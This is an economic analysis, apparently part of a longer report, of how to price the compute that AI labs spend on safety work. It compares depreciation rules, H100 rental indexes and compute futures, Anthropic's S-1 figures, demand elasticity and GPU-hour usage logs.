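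Safety announcements can cause the same confusion. Under the 0.14 rule, a lab that lends its safety team a new billion-dollar cluster for a month has spent about $27 million on safety, not a billion dollars. It has spent less if the cluster is old.

### How fast do chips lose value?

When Cottier and colleagues replaced the 0.14 figure with 0.10, their estimated costs fell by 15 percent on average, and when they replaced it with 0.18, the estimates rose by 10 percent. The effect is modest because a faster decline uses up a larger part of the chip's value each hour but also leaves the chip worth less by the time the run starts. In the $30,000 example, a new chip costs $0.79 an hour at 0.10 and $1.42 at 0.18, while a two-year-old chip costs $0.50 and $0.62. The choice of rate therefore matters most for safety work run on new chips.

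Straight-line depreciation has no such cancelling effect. A $30,000 chip costs $1.14 an hour over three years and $0.57 over six. In 2025, investors disagreed about which lifespan was right. According to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip and data-centre research firm SemiAnalysis, financial analysts criticised any cloud company that assumed six years, because they expected rents on old chips to collapse.

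In early 2026, however, SemiAnalysis found owners renewing H100 contracts at the same rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. Some of these contracts run to 2028, when the oldest H100s will be more than five years old. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps to arrange rentals, so it has some financial interest in an active market, but the renewals are hard to reconcile with a three-year life.

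They are also hard to reconcile with the 0.14 rule. Cottier and colleagues count a GPU's age from 90 days after it went on sale, regardless of when the lab bought it, so an H100 that cost $60,500 with its server and network at the end of 2022 would have been worth about $19,100 in July 2026. It would bring in about $20,600 a year before running costs at the $2.35 an hour that SemiAnalysis reports for one-year contracts in March. Few owners would sell a working machine for less than a year's rent, so its market value was probably well above $19,100. The rule depends on newer chips getting steadily cheaper for the work they do, but server makers were raising prices for a few months in 2026.

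A lab can publish a safety figure without settling this dispute, but it should say how long it assumed the hardware would last. Assuming three years instead of six doubles the annual depreciation, and readers can't work out from the total which life the lab used.

### Costs the formula leaves out

Cottier and colleagues say they don't count the interest on money borrowed to buy the hardware, or the data-centre building, its staff and its maintenance. Their formula also divides a year's loss of value by all 8,760 hours, so nobody is charged for idle hours. The table below adds some of these costs back for a new chip. It uses a 10 percent annual cost of capital, as in the earlier example of buying a chip a year early, and assumes the chip is idle a fifth of the time.

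| Costs included | Cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Card only | $1.10 |
| With server and network | $2.23 |
| With 10 percent cost of capital | $2.92 |
| With electricity | $3.00 |
| With a fifth of hours idle | $3.73 |

The last step can be far larger. The consulting firm BCG cites an estimate that companies outside the AI industry use as little as 5 percent of the capacity of some GPU clusters. At that rate, each useful hour on the chip in the table would cost about $58. BCG thinks utilization is much higher at leading AI labs, though still below 100 percent.

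If a lab's safety team uses 6 percent of the busy hours, it seems fair to charge it for 6 percent of the idle hours too. But if the lab keeps spare machines mainly to handle surges in customer demand, those idle hours are a cost of the product business, and the safety team's rate should be closer to $3.00 than $3.73.

Even $3.00 an hour is more than the $2.35 rent on a one-year H100 contract in March 2026. The likely reason is that most owners bought their H100s years ago and in bulk, while the table uses the 2026 list price of a single card and the 0.14 rule, which assumes a rapid early decline in value. With six-year straight-line depreciation, the $60,500 of hardware costs $1.15 an hour before interest.

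Another gap is that the main estimates cover only a model's final training run, whereas a lab's research, including safety research, consists largely of smaller experiments. For four models, including GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues also estimated total development compute by multiplying the final run's compute by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. On those estimates, amortized hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of each model's development cost, and research staff pay, including equity, made up 29 to 49 percent. Staff pay is therefore large enough to change safety's share of a combined budget in the way the earlier table showed.

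### Cloud prices and the factor of two

Cottier and colleagues also priced the same training runs at cloud rental rates. They chose a price for each model based on the chips it used, the cloud company its developer most likely dealt with and the date, using the rate for a three-year commitment by default. Quotes they requested from cloud companies were well below the public list prices, and they judged the three-year rate closest to what a developer would pay.

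The rental method gave costs about twice as high on average as the hardware-cost method. Growth was nearly the same under both, at 2.4 times a year since 2016 for hardware cost and 2.5 times for rental cost. Either method therefore works for estimating how fast a lab's spending grew in those years, as long as the analyst uses the same one throughout. Switching from hardware cost to rental prices partway through would make spending appear to roughly double even if it had not changed.

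Cottier and colleagues explain the gap by noting that big developers own their chips or have private agreements, which accounts for part of it. Rent also covers interest, buildings, idle machines and the cloud company's profit, which their formula leaves out, so these must account for another part. The factor of two is therefore an upper limit on the discount a lab gets by owning its hardware.

For two models, the developers had published enough to check both methods. BLOOM, an open model, took 1.16 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips. The amortized estimate was $0.8 million, or about 69 cents an hour, and the rental estimate was $1.99 million, or $1.71 an hour. The run's share of the project's grant suggests a true cost of about $1.2 million, which is between the two. For Meta's OPT-175B, the cost in the training log was $1.98 million, above both the amortized estimate of $0.7 million and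 the rental estimate of $1.5 million. Two cases can't show which method is better. Cottier and colleagues also estimate that, for a model trained on GPUs, the true amortized cost could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4 times their figure.

### The price of an H100-hour, 2023 to 2026

The H100 has the longest public price record of any chip that labs still use heavily. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* accompanies a price table that goes back to the first half of 2023. The on-demand prices are for chips that customers rent by the hour and can return at any time. The contract prices are for one-year rentals with a quarter of the rent paid in advance. The ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

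| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half 2023 | – | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
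| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

In the second quarter of 2024, an hour rented on demand cost about two-thirds more than an hour under a one-year contract. In October 2025, it cost about 50% more. The composite index is higher than the on-demand price in most periods because it gives the most weight to the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, whose public prices tend to be high.

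Prices for four- and five-year contracts are harder to observe because providers and labs negotiate them privately. SemiAnalysis reports that AI labs dominate this part of the market and often take 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, equivalent to roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Providers can borrow on good terms against such contracts, so they can charge less per hour than they would charge short-term customers. A lab estimating the replacement cost of its safety compute should probably use one-year contract prices.

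#### What moved the price

H100 rental prices peaked during a shortage, at around $8 an hour in early 2024 according to BCG. Rental companies then built up large stocks of chips and competed for customers, and most people in the business expected Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to make H100s much cheaper. By October 2025 a one-year H100 contract cost about $1.70 an hour.

Then demand grew faster than expected. Companies began to run freely available AI models on a large scale, people generated more images and video, and coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code used a great deal of compute. SemiAnalysis also says supply tightened. Memory chip prices rose to four or five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. Some cloud companies postponed or cancelled new clusters because the returns no longer looked good enough. Labs renewed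 the contracts on their old H100s, so these chips never came back onto the market.

By March 2026 the one-year rental price was $2.35, up almost 40 percent in five months, and customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some were competing to pay $14 an hour for Amazon's spare B200s, a newer chip.

On-demand prices hardly moved over the same five months, and the composite index fell slightly, from $2.84 to $2.80. SemiAnalysis explains that cloud companies usually hold their on-demand prices fixed for long periods and let the number of available machines change instead. An analyst who used the on-demand price to measure the cost of safety compute in February 2026 would have chosen a price at which nobody could rent a chip. As the earlier section on price theory explained, the value a lab gave up by using its chips for safety may have been far higher.

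#### One project, several bills

Suppose a lab runs the 720,000-hour safety project in October 2025 and repeats it in March 2026. The cost of the repeat depends on the pricing rule:

- At the current one-year contract rate, the project costs $1.22 million in October and $1.69 million in March.
- At the rate in a one-year contract that the lab signed in October, it costs $1.22 million both times.
- Under five-year straight-line depreciation, on $60,500 of hardware per chip, it costs about $995,000 both times.
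- Under the 0.14 rule, on the same hardware bought new in October 2023, it costs $841,000 in October and $736,000 in March.

The project's cost rises by 38 percent, stays the same or falls by 13 percent, though the safety team did the same work. A lab that reported rising safety spending in 2026 might have been doing more safety work or valuing the same work at a higher rent. If the lab published its GPU-hours alongside the dollars, readers could tell which.

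H100 rental prices vary even within one month. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed rentals, at $2.74 on 16 October, with a provisional median of $3.53 for advertised prices that week. The article cautions that the two use different data and time periods. The same month, Amazon was selling blocks of prepaid H100 time for $5.97 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which is regularly updated. The project would cost $1.97 million, $2.54 million or $4.30 million at these prices. Much of the spread reflects differences in service, since a customer who is guaranteed a block of machines on a certain date gets more than one who takes whatever is available.

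### Indexes and futures

Several companies now publish GPU rental price indexes, which they hope will become benchmarks like those for oil. BCG observes that each company collects and adjusts its data differently, so the indexes can show quite different prices for the same chip on the same day. They can even move in different directions. BCG reports that after January 2025, an H100 index from the data company Silicon Data ranged from 11 percent below its level that month to about 25 percent above it. SemiAnalysis' composite fell by 22 percent between the first quarter of 2025 and March 2026.

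Newer chips have the same problem. SemiAnalysis' composite price for the B200 was $3.68 an hour in April 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200's implied rental price at $9.52 on 28 November. The gap probably reflects both a real rise over seven months and a difference in method, but guessing the proportions would be risky. Anyone who publishes the dollar cost of a safety project should name the index as well as the date.

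Exchanges also want to sell futures, which are contracts that fix a price now for a later month. Wong and Graham (2026), in *The GPU compute index race begins*, describe major exchanges partnering with the new index companies. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets out one pair, based on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for an average month, and buyers could choose any of the next 36 months. The contracts settle in cash rather than computing time, so if the index ends the month 50 cents above the agreed price, the buyer receives $365 per contract.

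A lab could use the contracts to budget for safety work. If it planned the 720,000-hour project for a month next year, it could buy 986 H100 contracts today. If rents rose by then, the gain on the contracts would roughly cover the increase. A regulator could also use the contracts to find the market's expected price for a GPU-hour two years ahead, which is the price that matters for a safety requirement announced well in advance.

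CME Group planned to start trading compute futures on 5 October 2026, but it needed clearance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that approval would not come in time. The CFTC extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues" (EconoTimes, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*, 2026). CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the long review because Kalshi, an exchange best known for bets on events, already offered a similar product (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, 2026). By late October the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its request for comments, and exchanges were still preparing to launch (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*,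 2026).

A futures price would be a less reliable guide for computing than for oil. An oil trader who thinks next year's price is too high can buy oil today, store it and sell it forward, which keeps the two prices in line, but nobody can store a GPU-hour. 杨 makes this point in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, written for a Chinese financial news site, and adds that the usual formulas linking today's price to the futures price therefore don't apply. The price for next October would reflect little more than traders' expectations, and in the autumn of 2025 traders expected H100 rents to keep falling.

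The index may also differ from what a particular lab pays. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* notes that the indexes behind CME's contracts track on-demand prices. A lab with mostly one-year contracts to renew in March 2026 would have faced a 38 percent increase, and a hedge on an index that behaved like SemiAnalysis' composite would have paid it nothing.

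### A university prices its own cluster

The University of Chicago explains how it converts GPU-hours into dollars more carefully than most organisations do. It owns a cluster for academic research and estimates what its users' work would have cost in the cloud by multiplying their GPU-hours by public on-demand rates. Its *Value Delivered* page gives 810,100 GPU-hours for the year to date and a value of $2.7 million, or $3.33 per GPU-hour. The staff warn that readers are more likely to challenge this value than any other number on the site, and they explain whether each weakness in the estimate raises or lowers it.

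The cluster's scheduling software records that a job used a GPU but not which model, so the staff price every hour at the average rate for the chips installed at the time. Users compete hardest for the newest and most expensive chips, so the average probably understates the value. The estimate also leaves out what cloud companies charge for moving data, which can make up most of the bill for research work. However, anyone who bought this much computing would lower the cost by negotiating a discount, using spare capacity or reorganising the work. A 30 percent discount, for instance, would reduce the $2.7 million estimate to $1.9 million.

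The university says the figure is not what it saved by owning the cluster, since calculating that would require subtracting what it spent on chips, staff, power, cooling and networking. Its page shows a dollar figure only if someone has recorded the source and date of the rental rates. An AI lab could follow the same rules for its safety compute at almost no expense, and readers could then replace the lab's rate with their own.

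The $2.7 million is an estimate of replacement cost, which is what a funder would have to pay to buy the same computing for researchers who had no cluster. The university's purchase records would show how much it has spent. Neither figure reflects what else the chips could have done. A job that ran over a quiet weekend has the same value as one that kept a genetics group waiting for a week if both used the same number of hours. To tell them apart, the university would need to know which jobs were waiting at the time and how much the delay mattered to the people who had submitted them.

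## What company accounts show

A publicly traded company has to report what it spent on compute. Unlike a rental index or a cost model, this figure covers what the company actually paid for all its chips and under all its contracts. Accounts don't show what safety work cost, but they help with the harder question of how much revenue a lab gives up when it uses chips for safety rather than to serve customers.

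Anthropic filed the first version of its S-1, the document US companies file before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. An amendment a week later added third-quarter figures, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November.

### Compute spending by quarter

Anthropic's revenue was $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Each dollar of compute brought in $2.08 of revenue in the second quarter (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), which implies compute spending of $5.56 billion. Compute spending totaled $8.95 billion in the first half of the year (EconoTimes 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*) and $9.86 billion in the third quarter, 382 percent more than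 a year earlier (吕 2026, *Anthropic更新招股书*).

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute spending | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | $1.38bn | $2.05bn | $0.68 |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.73bn | $3.39bn | $1.40 |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.56bn | $5.56bn | $2.08 |
| Third quarter 2026 | $16.96bn | $9.86bn | $1.72 |

The first-quarter row is the first half minus the second quarter, and the 2025 compute figure is calculated from the 382 percent growth. Gan reports that Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. If spending doubled twice to reach $5.56 billion, it was about $1.4 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

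The ratio in the last column, which Anthropic calls its compute efficiency, divides all revenue by all compute, including the chips that train next year's model or run safety experiments. It is a reasonable measure of the whole business, but it badly understates the revenue from each dollar of compute used to serve customers.

Nearly all of this spending is contract cost. Anthropic's capital spending in the first half was $482 million, according to Tully, about a twentieth of its compute bill. The company is starting to buy chips for some data centres that other firms run. Depreciation will then replace part of the rent, and interest on money borrowed to buy the chips would normally appear on a separate line. The reported compute bill could therefore fall while Anthropic used as many chips as before, and anyone who used that bill to price safety compute would conclude that the compute had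 become cheaper.

### Why there is no line for safety

Company accounts group costs by activity, such as serving customers, research and development, or selling, and safety work doesn't fit into one group. For example, the experiments used to develop a program that checks a model's answers for signs of misuse would normally count as research. Running the program on paying customers' requests would normally count as a cost of serving them, and running it on free users' requests might fall into a third group. The accounts could therefore be correct without showing the program's total cost.

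Anthropic's spending on safety compute is hard to isolate because its compute is a single pool. Chips paid for under one contract may run a safety experiment in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon, so the company is never billed separately for safety. To calculate that spending, it would have to log the hours of each job, decide which jobs count as safety, and choose a price for each hour. It needs none of this to report its total compute spending. Anthropic keeps usage logs, and it has published a week of them in which safety took about 6 percent of research compute, but they are separate from its accounts.

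The accounts roughly separate paying customers from everyone else. Gan calculates from the filing that compute for paying customers was at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. At least $6.5 billion in that half therefore went to research, model development, the company's own use of its models, and free users. Nearly all safety research must fall within that $6.5 billion, but a lab that did hardly any could have the same figure. Gan also uses these shares to ask whether customers or capability research should give up compute for safety, which is a question for formal models.

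### The cost of the last hour

In the third quarter Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on a $5.0 billion bill for capacity rented on short contracts and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. The company said the short-contract capacity cost "significantly more" than similar capacity on multi-year contracts.

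This is useful evidence for pricing safety compute because it shows that Anthropic was paying two prices for similar chips at the same time. The average cost of an hour mixes the two. The marginal cost is the higher price, for short-term rentals, because the company adds those when it needs more compute and can drop them first when it needs less.

Anthropic did not say how much "significantly more" is, so suppose an hour costs $2 under a multi-year contract and $4 under a short-term one. The $4.86 billion spent on other compute would buy 2.43 billion hours, and the $5.0 billion spent on short-term compute would buy 1.25 billion. The average cost is then $2.68 an hour, which puts the 720,000-hour safety project at $1.93 million. But Anthropic would save $2.88 million if the safety team gave up its chips and the company let the same number of short-term hours lapse.

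| Short-term price, as a multiple of the multi-year price | Average price, as a multiple of the multi-year price | Short-term price, as a multiple of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 1.99 |

The loss is weak evidence about which row is right. The donation charge alone was more than three times the loss. A short-term price only 13 percent above the multi-year price would also have cost Anthropic about $570 million, enough to account for the whole loss.

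A slightly better clue is that compute spending grew faster than revenue. If Anthropic had kept earning $2.08 per dollar of compute, it would have spent $8.15 billion on compute in the third quarter, $1.71 billion less than it did. If the higher short-term price caused all of that difference, short-term compute cost about 52 percent more than multi-year compute, close to the first row of the table. This estimate is rough, because the price cuts that held back revenue would make the true premium smaller, as would any extra research compute in the quarter. Any short-term compute in the second-quarter figures would make the true premium larger, because Anthropic would already have been paying some of it.

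吕 describes the $5.0 billion as newly added, but total compute spending rose by only $4.3 billion between the two quarters. At least $0.7 billion of the second quarter's compute was therefore probably already short-term, since Anthropic seems unlikely to have given up multi-year capacity while it was short of chips.

#### What the premium says about the shadow price

As with the xAI deal, Anthropic's shadow price at the time was at least the price it agreed to pay at short notice. It could have afforded much more of the cheaper multi-year compute, and presumably would have used it if suppliers could have delivered it at once. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

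The floor may not last beyond those months. Anthropic told investors that its own dedicated infrastructure will let it replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity as it comes online. 吕 puts the amount due under its compute and infrastructure commitments in the twelve months from October 2026 at $69.8 billion, compared with about $39.5 billion for a year of compute at the third quarter's rate. Tully reports that 70 percent of the company's infrastructure contracts by value are non-cancellable, so if the new capacity arrives on time and demand does not keep up, the price of the last hour of compute could drop well below what Anthropic pays for it.

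### Revenue per dollar of customer compute

The accounts can also put a figure on the customer work that a safety project displaces. The calculation divides revenue by the compute that earned it, using the same period for both:

first-half revenue ÷ (paying customers' share × first-half compute) = $16.29bn ÷ (0.27 × $8.95bn) = $6.74

Paying customers used at most 27 percent of the compute, so each dollar of compute spent on them brought in at least $6.74, give or take a few cents for rounding in the share. Compute for serving customers therefore took at most 15 percent of revenue, leaving at least 85 percent. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* has the same figure in its headline, probably for the same margin.

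The accounts firmly support only the half-year figure of about $6.70 in revenue per dollar of compute used by paying customers. The second-quarter figure could plausibly be $7 or more, but only if customers took less than about 30 percent of compute spending, since revenue that quarter was $2.08 per dollar of all compute. At their half-year share of 27 percent, each dollar of their compute would have earned $7.70. Their share probably rose during the half-year, however, because revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter while compute spending grew by 64 percent. If customers' compute grew exactly as fast as revenue, their share rose from about 21 percent to 31 percent and each dollar earned $6.74 in both quarters.

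A year earlier the figure was far lower. 吕's growth rates imply that Anthropic earned $2.55 billion on $4.38 billion of compute in the first nine months of 2025, or 58 cents per dollar. Tully puts the last quarter at just under 70 cents, so the full-year figure was between the two. Dividing by the 38 percent share gives about $1.50 to $1.80 of revenue per dollar of customer compute, again as a minimum. The revenue that a dollar of safety compute might displace seems to have roughly quadrupled within a year, while the rental price of an H100 changed much less.

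Suppose the 720,000-hour safety project uses $2.16 million of compute, at $3 an hour. If those chips would otherwise have earned as much as the average chip serving customers, the lab gave up $14.6 million of revenue. The lost profit would be a little smaller, because the lab avoids costs such as customer support and payment fees. The $2.16 million doesn't reduce the lost profit if that cost is sunk.

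### Whether one more hour earns the average

The $14.6 million estimate assumes that the displaced customers would have paid as much per hour as the customers the lab served. That is right if the lab has fixed its prices and is turning customers away, because it could then sell an extra hour at the same price to someone already waiting.

Anthropic's statement that demand has exceeded its capacity fits this case, as does its willingness to pay extra for chips it could get quickly. But an extra hour would not always earn the average. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee who reaches a usage limit would welcome the extra hour but pay nothing more for it that month. The lab would benefit later, if the subscriber renewed instead of leaving for a competitor.

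The calculation changes if nobody is waiting and the lab has to lower its prices to sell more. The extra sales bring in money, but the lab also earns less on everything it was selling already. How much is left depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent:

revenue from one more unit = P × (1 − 1/e)

Here P is the price. Suppose a lab sells 1,000 units at $100 each and e is 1.1. To sell ten more units, it has to cut the price of every unit to about $99.10. Its revenue rises from $100,000 to about $100,090, so the ten extra units add about $90, or 9 percent of the $1,000 they would have added at the original price.

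An elasticity of 1.1 is close to the estimates Gan cites from Demirer and colleagues (2025), who put the short-run elasticity of demand for language-model tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for, just above one. The table applies several elasticities to the $6.74 average and to the project that uses $2.16 million of compute.

| Assumption | Revenue from one more dollar of compute | Revenue the safety project displaces |
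|---|---|---|
| Customers waiting at a fixed price | $6.74 | $14.6m |
| Elasticity of 3 | $4.50 | $9.7m |
| Elasticity of 2 | $3.37 | $7.3m |
| Elasticity of 1.5 | $2.25 | $4.9m |
| Elasticity of 1.17 | $0.98 | $2.1m |
| Elasticity of 1.1 | $0.61 | $1.3m |

The same accounts give an opportunity cost of $1.3 million to $14.6 million for one project, depending on how customers would respond to a price the lab has not tried. In the bottom row, the lab gives up less revenue than the chips cost.

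#### Which row fits Anthropic

The row for 1.17 corresponds to a seller that maximizes profit and can get as much compute as it likes at a steady cost. Such a seller sets its price so that the last unit sold adds as much revenue as it costs, which happens at an elasticity of about 1.17 when compute is 15 percent of revenue. An 85 percent margin is therefore what a seller with ample chips would choose if demand for its models responded to price about as weakly as Demirer and colleagues found. On that reading, high revenue per dollar of compute comes from pricing power and is not evidence of scarcity, so the opportunity cost of safety compute is what the compute costs.

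That reading is hard to reconcile with the third quarter. At an elasticity of 1.1 or 1.17, a company that rented extra chips at a premium to serve customers would lose money on every hour it rented. So at least one of three things must be true. Demand for Anthropic's own models may respond more strongly to price than demand for tokens in general, which is likely, since its customers can switch to OpenAI or Google. Anthropic may be turning customers away, or it may have rented the expensive chips for research or for customers it expects to pay more later.

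In each of these cases, an hour of compute was worth at least the short-term price to Anthropic, which is about 1.25 to 2 times its average cost on the assumptions in the earlier table. If Anthropic sold the marginal hour to customers at falling prices, the same multiples imply an elasticity of at least 1.2 to 1.4. The bottom two rows are then too low for the third quarter of 2026, though they might fit a quarter when Anthropic had spare chips.

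The top row also has a problem. Nolan reports that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. A seller with a long queue of customers would normally raise its prices. But the new versions may cost less to run, and large customers may have negotiated their discounts long before.

These figures aren't enough to estimate the elasticity. Third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion at the old prices, so the cut lowered average prices by 3.4 percent, while usage at constant prices grew by about 52 percent. With an elasticity of 1.1, the price cut would explain about 4 points of that growth. The rest probably came from new models, new customers and more work per customer, all of which would have raised sales without any change in price.

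Gan adds that these are short-run estimates and that demand may respond more strongly over a longer period. Companies need time to build products around a cheaper model. A lab planning a safety programme for the year after next should therefore use a higher elasticity than one planning for next month, which raises the revenue it expects to give up. Extra chips that arrive by then would reduce that loss, since the lab could serve those customers without taking computing power from safety.

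All of these figures leave out capability research, which earns nothing in the quarter when it is done. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI systems improve their successors, and thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Managers who believe that might value an hour of compute used for research above any hour they could sell. Revenue per dollar of compute doesn't measure that preference, so the customer figure at best estimates the value of one of the uses that safety compute displaces.

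### Research spending at three labs

Denain and Wu (2026), in Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compare what three companies spent on research and development compute with the cost of the final training runs for their released models. Two of the three, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, had just published their spending in order to list shares in Hong Kong.

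| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Safety research isn't listed separately here either, but most of it must fall in this larger part, because it consists largely of experiments.

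This matters when a lab compares its safety spending with the cost of training a model. Suppose a lab with OpenAI's 2024 budget had spent $300 million on safety compute. It could accurately report that as 6 percent of its spending on research and development compute or as more than 60 percent of its spending on final training runs.

#### Two kinds of price in one fraction

The research and development totals are what the companies paid, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They divided the number of arithmetic operations in each run by the number a chip actually completes in an hour, then multiplied the resulting GPU-hours by a price.

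Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. Denain and Wu put the speed reached in pretraining at 15 to 35 percent of the peak. At 25 percent, a hypothetical run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.12 million GPU-hours. They assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, so the run would cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. Over the full ranges of both speed and price, the cost would be between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

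This kind of share depends on the assumed price, because the price affects only the numerator. With everything else unchanged, MiniMax's 22.6 percent would be about 16 percent at $1.50 an hour and 32 percent at $3.00. Estimating safety's share by pricing safety GPU-hours at a market rate and dividing by a lab's reported compute bill has the same problem, and overstates the share if the lab pays less than the market rate.

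A single model can also change the result substantially. MiniMax's video generator Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40 percent of the company's estimated final training cost, and estimates of that model's cost range from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12 percent. Denain and Wu note that this figure is too low because they couldn't also remove the research behind Hailuo from the total.

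Differences in what the accounts cover also weaken the comparison of Z.ai with the other companies. MiniMax rents all its research compute from cloud companies, so its bill is complete. Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, but its published figure covers only the fees it paid to outside providers for research. If a lab ran its safety experiments on its own machines, accounts like these would show no spending on them.

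Denain and Wu also caution that spending is not the same as computation. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail, researchers stop to fix errors and machines wait between tasks. A safety team that takes 6 percent of a lab's research spending probably completes less than 6 percent of the computation. But other teams can't use the chips while the safety team holds them, so chip-hours are a better measure of opportunity cost than computation completed.

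The split of compute between research and serving customers also varies across labs and years. Gan collects estimates that put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and at about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025. If a lab kept safety at a constant percentage of its research compute while research fell from three quarters to half of its total compute, safety's share of the total would fall by a third.

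### List price as a fourth price

Labs also use their own models, and they can value that use at what a customer would pay. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which are the prices a lab publicly charges per token. The list price is a fourth way to value compute, alongside the rental price, the hardware cost and the opportunity cost. Unlike the rental price and the hardware cost, it includes payment for the model as well as for the use of chips.

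The list price is usually far above the cost of the compute. If compute cost OpenAI the same share of its prices as it cost Anthropic in the first half of 2026, AI use with a list price of $2,400 would take about $360 of compute. The true figure could be lower, since Anthropic's revenue reflects discounts and a list price does not, but OpenAI's costs may be quite different.

Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, each of whom uses $2,400 of AI on 250 days a year. Their AI use costs $60 million a year at list prices, but about $8.9 million at Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute. The difference could easily make up most of a reported safety budget. The $60 million may also be too low, because it is based on a median multiplied by the number of staff. If a few researchers run large teams of AI agents, the mean will be well above the median and the real total will be higher.

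The list price is a fair measure of what safety work would cost outside the lab, because a university group running the same tests on the same model would have to pay about that much. It is also close to the opportunity cost when paying customers are waiting for the capacity that staff are using. It is far too high for work on machines that would otherwise be idle.

List prices also change for reasons unrelated to how much AI the staff use. If a lab cut its prices by 30 percent and its researchers kept sending the same requests, their reported AI use would fall from $2,400 a day to $1,680. If the lower price also attracted more customers than the lab could serve, the opportunity cost of the researchers' requests would rise.

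## Usage logs that count GPU-hours

A lab can report its safety effort without choosing a price by logging each job in GPU-hours and publishing the percentage that went to safety. Applying the same price to every GPU-hour wouldn't change that percentage. The lab still has to decide which jobs count as safety work, what total to compare them with, and how to add up hours on chips of very different speeds.

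### One week at Anthropic

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, EconoTimes reports. The same day it also released measurements of how much of its AI research Claude does and how well staff oversee its AI agents. According to Wheatley, Anthropic described its methods so that other labs could take the same measurements.

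The 6 percent is a share of research and development compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers, so safety's share of all compute was smaller. Gan's collection of estimates puts research and development at about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If that still held in July 2026, safety used about 3.6 percent of the company's total compute.

EconoTimes also reports that AI-driven research and development made up about 12 percent of the same research compute. AI agents can do safety research too, so this share may overlap with the 6 percent, and adding the two would be a mistake.

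According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic says the share does not directly measure its overall safety effort, because safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model. Anthropic also expects its numbers to shift if labs coordinate to slow AI development. It plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations check such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

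A low share of GPU-hours doesn't necessarily mean that a lab puts little effort into safety. A team of 50 people who mostly read a model's answers might need 500 chips, while a team of the same size that trains its own test models might need 10,000. But usage logs don't distinguish a safety team that needed few chips from one that asked for many and didn't get them.

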